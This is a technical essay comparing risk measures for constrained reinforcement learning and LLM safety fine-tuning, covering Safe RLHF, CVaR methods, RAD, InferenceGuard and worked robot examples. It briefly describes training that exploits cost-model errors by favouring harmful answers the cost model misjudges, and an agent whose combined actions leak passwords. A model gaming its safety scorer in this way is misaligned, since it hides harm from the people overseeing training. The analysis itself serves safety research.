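Rare failures can also make the test unreliable. Its main version uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample mean is roughly Gaussian. Suppose 99% of a model's answers score −0.5 and the other 1% are harmful and score 100, so the mean is 0.505 and exceeds a cap of 0. A test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer. Every score is then −0.5 and the model passes, even if the designer set $\delta$ to 5%.

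Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs no Gaussian assumption but requires a known range for the scores. If scores could range from −0.5 to 100, a test based on this inequality would need about 60,000 prompts to pass even a model that always scored −0.5.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

A mean over all prompts and answers can hide two kinds of rare failure. One model might always answer one prompt in 100 harmfully, while another might answer every prompt harmfully once in 100 attempts. If a harmful answer scores 100 and any other answer scores 0, both models have the same overall cost distribution as the gambling policy.

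| At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Mean | CVaR over all answers | CVaR for each prompt, averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt in 100 always gets a harmful answer | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Every prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF do not distinguish either model from one that always scores 1. A limit on the CVaR over all answers covers both kinds of failure. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs reflects rare bad answers but can understate the risk from rare prompts that lead to bad answers, because it never exceeds the CVaR over all answers and can be much lower.

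Even the CVaR over all answers depends on how often each prompt appears in the data. If the dangerous prompt is one in 10,000 prompts, that CVaR is only 0.2, but a malicious user can send it on purpose and get a harmful answer every time. Protecting against such users requires a limit for each prompt, including prompts the developer has not thought of. RePO penalizes every harmful answer it samples, whatever the prompt, but it seldom samples answers to rare prompts.

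A third kind of tail arises in long tasks, where a model takes many actions and any of them may cause harm. The methods in the next two subsections do not address this tail.

### CVaR of repeated answers

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced RA-RLHF, which maximizes the CVaR of the reward instead of its mean. It samples texts, ranks them by reward and trains on those with the lowest rewards. The experiments used GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on three writing tasks. The paper reports that RA-RLHF did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts and avoided harm on toxic ones.

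RA-RLHF needs a separate model for each tail fraction. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes the tail fraction $\varepsilon$ as an input. An operator can then choose a small fraction for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\big(\text{reward of the answers to } x\big)\Big] ,$$

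where CVaR is now the mean reward of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers. This is an average of per-prompt CVaRs, so good answers to most prompts can still pay for bad answers to a few.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M. On the harmfulness task, the worst fifth of the original model's answers had an average cost score of 2.83. RA-RLHF lowered this average to −5.57 when trained with $\varepsilon = 0.9$, a setting close to using the ordinary mean, and to −8.48 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The single adjustable model reached −8.54, about the same as the −8.58 of an RA-RLHF model trained specifically for the worst fifth.

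Training on the tail helped considerably on this task and didn't worsen typical answers. Over the worst 80% of answers, the model trained at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ still had the lower average cost (−9.14 against −8.74). On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the model trained at $\varepsilon = 0.9$ scored higher over the worst 80%, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

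Pythia-70M has only 70 million parameters, although Liu and colleagues also tested models with up to eight billion. The harmfulness score does not measure whether the answers were useful. Both methods maximize CVaR instead of limiting it, so neither guarantees a particular level of safety.

### Comparing costs with a reference model

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, aim for a stronger condition called *first-order stochastic dominance*. For every threshold, the new model's cost must be no more likely to exceed it than the reference model's cost. Any upper bound on the reference model's mean cost, violation probability or CVaR then also holds for the new model.

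The constraint that their method, RAD, actually uses is weaker. Let $Q(q)$ be the score below which a fraction $q$ of a model's answers fall. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\, 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa ,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ can emphasize the tail and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Wherever the new model is worse, the maximum is 0. Improvements on ordinary answers can therefore satisfy the constraint while the tail gets worse.

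For example, let the reference be the steady policy, which always costs 1. With equal weights, the gambling policy improves on it by 1 in 99% of episodes, for a total of 0.99. The increase in cost from 1 to 100 in the remaining 1% does not count. If all the weight is on the worst 5%, the measured improvement is still 0.8, even though the CVaR rises from 1 to 20. Chittepu and colleagues prove that RAD lowers the CVaR by at least $\kappa$ if the new model is nowhere worse than the reference. They say this is typically close to true by the end of training.

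One experiment compared Safe RLHF with RAD by training Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgments of helpfulness and harm. The cost model classified 55% of the reference model's answers as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and between 88% and 97% after RAD, depending on RAD's weights. The version of RAD that emphasized the worst tenth of outcomes reached 97%. It had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost, and its answers received lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. The version with equal weights reached 92%, so RAD did not always produce more safe answers than Safe RLHF, which limits the mean cost.

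The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts and more harmful on 25%, with ties on the rest. One other tail-weighted version had a larger lead, 30% to 21%. Each figure is an average over three training runs. RAD used a different learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

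The strength of a guarantee relative to a reference model depends on how safe the reference is. Here, a model could match the reference everywhere and still give harmful answers 45% of the time. If the reference's worst tenth of answers had an average cost of 40, an improvement of 10 would still leave an average of 30. To get an absolute guarantee, the developer has to test the reference's tail, which takes as many samples as testing the new model directly, so the comparison saves effort only if the reference already has a long safety record.

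### Tracking a safety budget while writing

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and controls how it writes each answer. Its method, InferenceGuard, subtracts the cost of each partial answer from a safety budget, as in Sauté RL. A small network uses the model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict how possible continuations will turn out, and a search picks among them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model writes.

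The theory behind InferenceGuard guarantees that answers stay within the cost budget with probability 1, for each prompt and each attempt. It assumes that costs are never negative, so harmless text cannot restore any of the budget. To meet this assumption, a signed cost score like the one in Safe RLHF would have to be clipped at 0.

An almost-sure limit is more realistic for text generation than for robotics. The next state is exactly the text so far plus the chosen token, so no random disturbance can push the model over the limit. The limit is feasible if a safe continuation, such as a refusal, is always available, but the search must still find that continuation.

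In tests, 91.04% of answers were safe with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made safer. The Alpaca-7B result is well below probability 1. The practical version of the method uses a finite penalty, a learned prediction and a limited search, any of which can allow an unsafe answer.

### What the cost score leaves out

For any of these methods, the probability of a harmful answer satisfies

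$$\mathbb{P}(\text{harmful}) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(C > 0) + \mathbb{P}(\text{harmful and } C \le 0) .$$

A limit on $C$ can control only the first term; the second is the cost model's error. The cost models of Dai and colleagues classified between 85% and 96% of test answers correctly. If 5% of a model's answers were harmful but had negative scores, even an almost-sure limit on $C$ would not rule out any of them.

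Training can also increase this error, because it favors answers with a high reward and a low cost score, including harmful answers that the cost model misjudges. The cost model may therefore be less accurate on the trained model's answers than on the earlier answers used to test it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that human evaluation would be a valuable check. Human labels are also noisy, and crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study agreed with one another about safety only 67% of the time.

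The score is also a poor measure of severity. In Safe RLHF, a score of $C$ corresponds to an estimated probability of $1/(1+e^{-C})$ that an answer is harmful. Scores of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 99.995%, so doubling the score does not double the harm. An obvious insult could score higher than subtly worded instructions for making a weapon. The training comparisons show which of two answers is worse, but not by how much. A limit on the CVaR of $C$ therefore does not limit the average harm of the worst answers.

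HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without safety labels. Adding the same number to every score would not change any comparison, so a score of 0 no longer marks the boundary between safe and harmful. Chittepu and colleagues describe the same kind of training for RAD. Such a shift does not affect RAD's constraint, which depends only on differences between scores, but it can change the reported percentages of safe answers.

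### Long tasks

Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges, and Dai and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. The other training methods also score one answer at a time. InferenceGuard tracks cost over many steps, but these steps are the tokens of a single answer.

When a model operates a computer, small risks per action add up over a long task, as they do for the robot. A cost model that scores each action separately can also miss harm that arises from a combination of actions. For example, reading a file of passwords and sending an email may each look harmless, but together they leak the passwords if the email contains them.

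To cover this tail, the cost model would have to score the whole history of a task, and the limit would have to apply to the total cost. Each task would then provide only one sample of $C$ and take as much computation as hundreds or thousands of answers. The argument for almost-sure safety would also weaken, because websites, programs and other people can respond in ways the language model does not control.

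## When is limiting the average cost the right choice?

A limit on mean cost is the right choice if the assigned costs reflect how bad each outcome is, and if losses are numerous and independent enough to average out. In that case, a tail limit can lead to more harm overall. The case for the mean weakens when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome would be, many machines can fail at once, or a single failure ends the operation.

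### Costs that already reflect severity

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms chooses as if maximizing the mean of some *utility function*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the axioms, which are roughly as follows.

- *Completeness:* the person can compare any two gambles.
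- *Transitivity:* someone who prefers A to B and B to Z also prefers A to Z.
- *Continuity:* if B ranks between A and Z, some random mixture of A and Z is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence:* mixing A and B in the same proportion with a third gamble does not change which of them the person prefers.

A designer can use continuity to set the costs. Suppose the designer considers a shift of brushing against shelves exactly as bad as a 1% chance of a fall that blocks the main aisle. If the brushing costs 1, the fall must cost 100. The steady and gambling policies are then equally bad by construction. A designer who thinks the gambling policy is worse has set the cost of a fall too low. If a fall costs 1,000, the gambling policy has a mean cost of 10, which exceeds the cap of 1.

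When the costs already reflect how severe each outcome is, a tail measure counts severity twice. A limit of 10 on the CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ rules out the gambling policy, whose CVaR is 20, but allows a policy that costs 10 in every shift, which does ten times as much harm on average.

The theorem does not quite justify a cap on $\mathbb{E}[C]$. It assigns utilities to whole outcomes, so treating an episode's harm as a discounted sum of step costs is an extra assumption. It also does not imply a fixed cap. Someone who maximizes expected utility trades reward for safety at a constant rate, which acts as a Lagrange multiplier, and a cap has the same effect only if the multiplier it produces happens to equal that rate.

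### Losses that average out

Even an operator who dislikes variation need not worry much about it over many independent shifts. If the cost of one shift has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $n$ independent shifts has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For the gambling policy, $\sigma$ is about 10, so the average cost over 10,000 shifts has mean 1 and standard deviation about 0.1. The CVaR of that average at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ is about 1.2, compared with 20 for a single shift. However, pooling shifts protects only the operator and doesn't help a person hit by a falling robot.

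A mean limit is also easier to work with, because it needs no record of past costs and a learner can use every episode. Luo and Delage (2026) point out in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that standard policy-gradient methods for CVaR update the policy using only the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, these methods discard 950 of every 1,000 episodes. The advantage of the mean is smaller when all cost comes from rare falls, because most episodes then contain no cost to learn from.

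### Copies that fail together

Suppose 10,000 robots run the same policy, and each falls in 1% of shifts. If they fall independently, an average of 100 fall per shift, with a standard deviation of about 10. If they only fall all at once, for example because of a faulty software update or an unfamiliar floor marking, the average is still 100, but each shift has a 1% chance of 10,000 falls and a 99% chance of none.

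Even a weak dependence defeats pooling. If the costs of any two robots have correlation $r$, the variance of the average cost is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,r\Big) .$$

As the fleet grows, the first term approaches zero but the second approaches $\sigma^2 r$. With $r = 0.01$ and 10,000 robots, the standard deviation of the number of falls is 100 instead of 10. Adding more robots hardly reduces the variation relative to the mean.

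Correlation between failures matters if harm grows faster than the number of failures. Staff who can lift 300 robots a shift can cope with 100 falls, but 10,000 falls would stop the business. A tail limit has to apply to the fleet's total cost rather than to each robot's, because a single robot's cost distribution is the same whether or not the others fall with it. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the CVaR of the number of falls is below 130 if the robots fall independently and 10,000 if they fall together.

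Shared causes also make testing harder. Ten thousand copies working on the same day provide only one observation of a fault that affects them all, so $n$ in the $3/n$ rule for that fault must be the number of days rather than the number of robot shifts.

### Losses that end the process

Averaging over time assumes that there will be a next shift. Suppose a company with reserves of 50 earns 2 per shift from the ramp shortcut, and a fall costs it 100. The average gain is 1 per shift. But there is a 21% probability that the first fall comes within 24 shifts, before the company can pay for it. The company would then go bankrupt and miss the later shifts that would have made up for the loss.

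Expected-utility theory can handle bankruptcy if its cost includes everything the company would have earned later. The mean is then still the right measure, but assigning a cost of 100 to each fall is wrong when reserves are low. If the designer cannot value what would be lost, limiting the probability of ruin over the whole planned lifetime is safer than capping the mean cost of each shift.

### When nobody knows the scale of harm

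Suppose the true cost of a fall is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000. Expected-utility theory uses the average, 5,050, so the gambling policy has a mean cost of 50.5. This result depends almost entirely on the pessimistic estimate, which may be little more than a guess. CVaR has the same weakness because it also grows in proportion to the assigned cost of a fall.

A chance constraint requires less knowledge, since the designer only has to say which outcomes are severe. Chow and colleagues consider it particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a collision with an obstacle.

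If harm has no upper limit, its mean may be infinite. In the St. Petersburg paradox, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2^n$ dollars if that takes $n$ tosses. The expected payment is infinite. If an accident caused harm distributed in this way, the mean harm would be infinite whether the accident had a one-in-a-million chance or an even chance of happening, so no finite cap on the mean would allow either risk. The CVaR would also be infinite in both cases, but the violation probability would still differ.

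The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to such cases, including insisting that utility is bounded and treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. A VaR limit resembles the second response, because an outcome with probability below $\varepsilon$ cannot violate the limit by itself.

### VaR and diversification

Because VaR does not measure how severe losses are beyond its level, it can encourage an operator to concentrate risk. Suppose two robots each fall in 4% of shifts, at a cost of 100. If they share a ramp, they either both fall because of a wet patch or both stay upright, whereas on separate ramps they fall independently.

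| Total cost of both robots | Same ramp | Separate ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 8 |
| Probability that both fall | 4% | 0.16% |
| VaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 160 | 103 |

A VaR limit of 50 permits only the shared ramp, because spreading the risk raises the chance of at least one fall to 7.8%, above the permitted 5%. But a double accident is 25 times as likely on the shared ramp as when the risk is spread.

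Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, propose four properties that a risk measure should have, and they call a measure with all four *coherent*. In terms of cost, the properties are:

1. If one policy costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
2. Adding a fixed amount to the cost of every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
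3. Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
4. The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks (*subadditivity*).

VaR lacks subadditivity. Each robot's VaR is 0, but when the robots use separate ramps, their combined VaR is 100. The mean and CVaR have all four properties.

Subadditivity has critics as well. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* considers how much capital an insurer must hold. A subadditive rule can let two merged companies hold so much less capital than they held separately that the risk of a shortfall rises. At a suitable confidence level, VaR avoids this problem and minimizes what the paper considers a reasonable measure of total cost. The objection is about how much capital to hold, so it has less force when the designer uses CVaR only to choose between policies.

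### What CVaR ignores

CVaR violates the independence axiom. Suppose that on the upper floor, the robot can take a slow route that always costs 5, or a ramp with a 1% chance of a cost of 100. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the CVaR is 5 for the slow route and 20 for the ramp, so the slow route ranks better. Now suppose the robot goes upstairs in only 1% of shifts and has no cost in the others. Over all shifts, the CVaR is 1 with the slow route and 0.2 with the ramp, so the ranking reverses. The shifts spent downstairs are the same under either choice, so by the independence axiom they should not affect the ranking. The reversal is also a form of time inconsistency, since the robot would plan to take the ramp but switch to the slow route on reaching the upper floor.

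Some philosophers and economists reject the independence axiom. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function can produce both choices. Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* allows both by giving extra weight to worse outcomes. CVaR is an extreme case that gives no weight to outcomes outside the worst fraction $\varepsilon$.

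Whether a tail measure counts severity twice therefore depends on whether rationality requires the independence axiom. A designer who rejects the axiom can care about the spread of outcomes even when each cost correctly reflects how bad its outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections to theories without the axiom, including that they can lead people to make inconsistent plans over time and to turn down free information.

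Improvements outside the tail also leave CVaR unchanged, which can stall learning. Suppose an untrained robot falls in 20% of shifts, at a cost of 100. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, its CVaR is 100. Halving the rate of falls halves the mean cost from 20 to 10 but leaves the CVaR at 100, because falls still fill the worst 5% of shifts. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this *blindness to success* and proves that the chance of avoiding it shrinks exponentially with the gap between the failure rate and $\varepsilon$ (here 20% and 5%).

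Luo and Delage reduce the problem by adding a second term to the objective: the average VaR over all levels inside the tail. This average equals the CVaR, but a learner can estimate it with a recursion that uses all episodes. In tests where they could verify risk-averse behavior, the combined method learned from considerably fewer samples than the standard CVaR method.

### Limiting the mean of a convex function

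A designer can penalize severity more heavily and still keep the independence axiom, by capping the mean of an increasing convex function of the total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(C)] \;\le\; b .$$

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that early work on risk in MDPs transformed the cost in this way to magnify the influence of large costs. For non-negative costs and $f(\ell) > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

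$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \;\le\; \frac{b}{f(\ell)} .$$

With $f(C) = C^2$, a cost twice as large has to be four times as rare. The mean square is 1 for the steady policy and 100 for the gambling policy. A cap of $b = 4$ allows the steady policy but not the gambling policy, and it limits the probability of a cost of 100 to one in 2,500. In expected-utility terms, $f(C)$ is the harm, and $C$ only records what happened, such as the time spent blocking an aisle.

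A limit on the expected overshoot $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\eta, 0)]$ with a fixed threshold $\eta$ is another limit of this kind. CVaR uses the same function, but its best threshold differs between policies, so CVaR, unlike the fixed overshoot, violates the independence axiom.

With this approach, the policy must react to the cost so far, as it must under a CVaR limit. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines the usual state augmentation with a method that computes the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean. With discounting, the method requires that multiplying all totals by the discount factor never changes which distribution is better. Squares meet this condition, but exponentials do not. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) reports finding no earlier tabular algorithm that learns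 the best stationary policy for a discounted exponential objective.

The designer must also choose the curvature of $f$, and Chow and colleagues say the parameter of an exponential is often difficult to choose. Mild caution about small costs can imply extreme caution about large ones. Suppose the designer uses an exponential function and considers a certain cost of 6 as bad as an even chance of 0 or 10, which implies $\theta \approx 0.082$. A certain cost of 6 is then as bad as a one-in-5,800 chance of a cost of 100, whereas under the mean it would be as bad as a 6% chance of that cost. Matthew Rabin proved a similar result for money in 2000. An expected-utility maximizer who always rejects an even chance of losing \$100 or winning \$110 must also reject an even chance of losing \$1,000 or winning any amount.

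Finally, estimating the mean of a steep function of the cost takes more data, because it depends even more on rare accidents than the mean square does. If a robot has a cost of 10 in 1% of shifts and a cost of 100 in 0.01%, the larger accident accounts for 9% of the mean cost, half of the mean square and 99% of the mean of $e^{0.1C} - 1$.

### Matching the limit to the situation

| Situation | Suitable limit | What the designer must know |
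|---|---|---|
| Many small, independent losses, such as packet delays or scraped shelves | Mean of $C$ | The relative harm of each event |
| Harm grows faster than the recorded cost | Mean of a convex function of $C$ | How fast harm grows |
| One clearly defined failure, with unknown or unbounded harm | Violation probability | Which outcomes count as failures |
| Severity varies, and the spread of outcomes matters in itself | CVaR of $C$, with a mean limit for routine harm | The cost scale and a tail fraction |
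| Copies of one policy may fail together | CVaR or mean of a convex function, applied to the fleet's total | How failures depend on shared causes |
| One failure ends the operation | Undiscounted failure probability over the planned lifetime | How long the operation should last |
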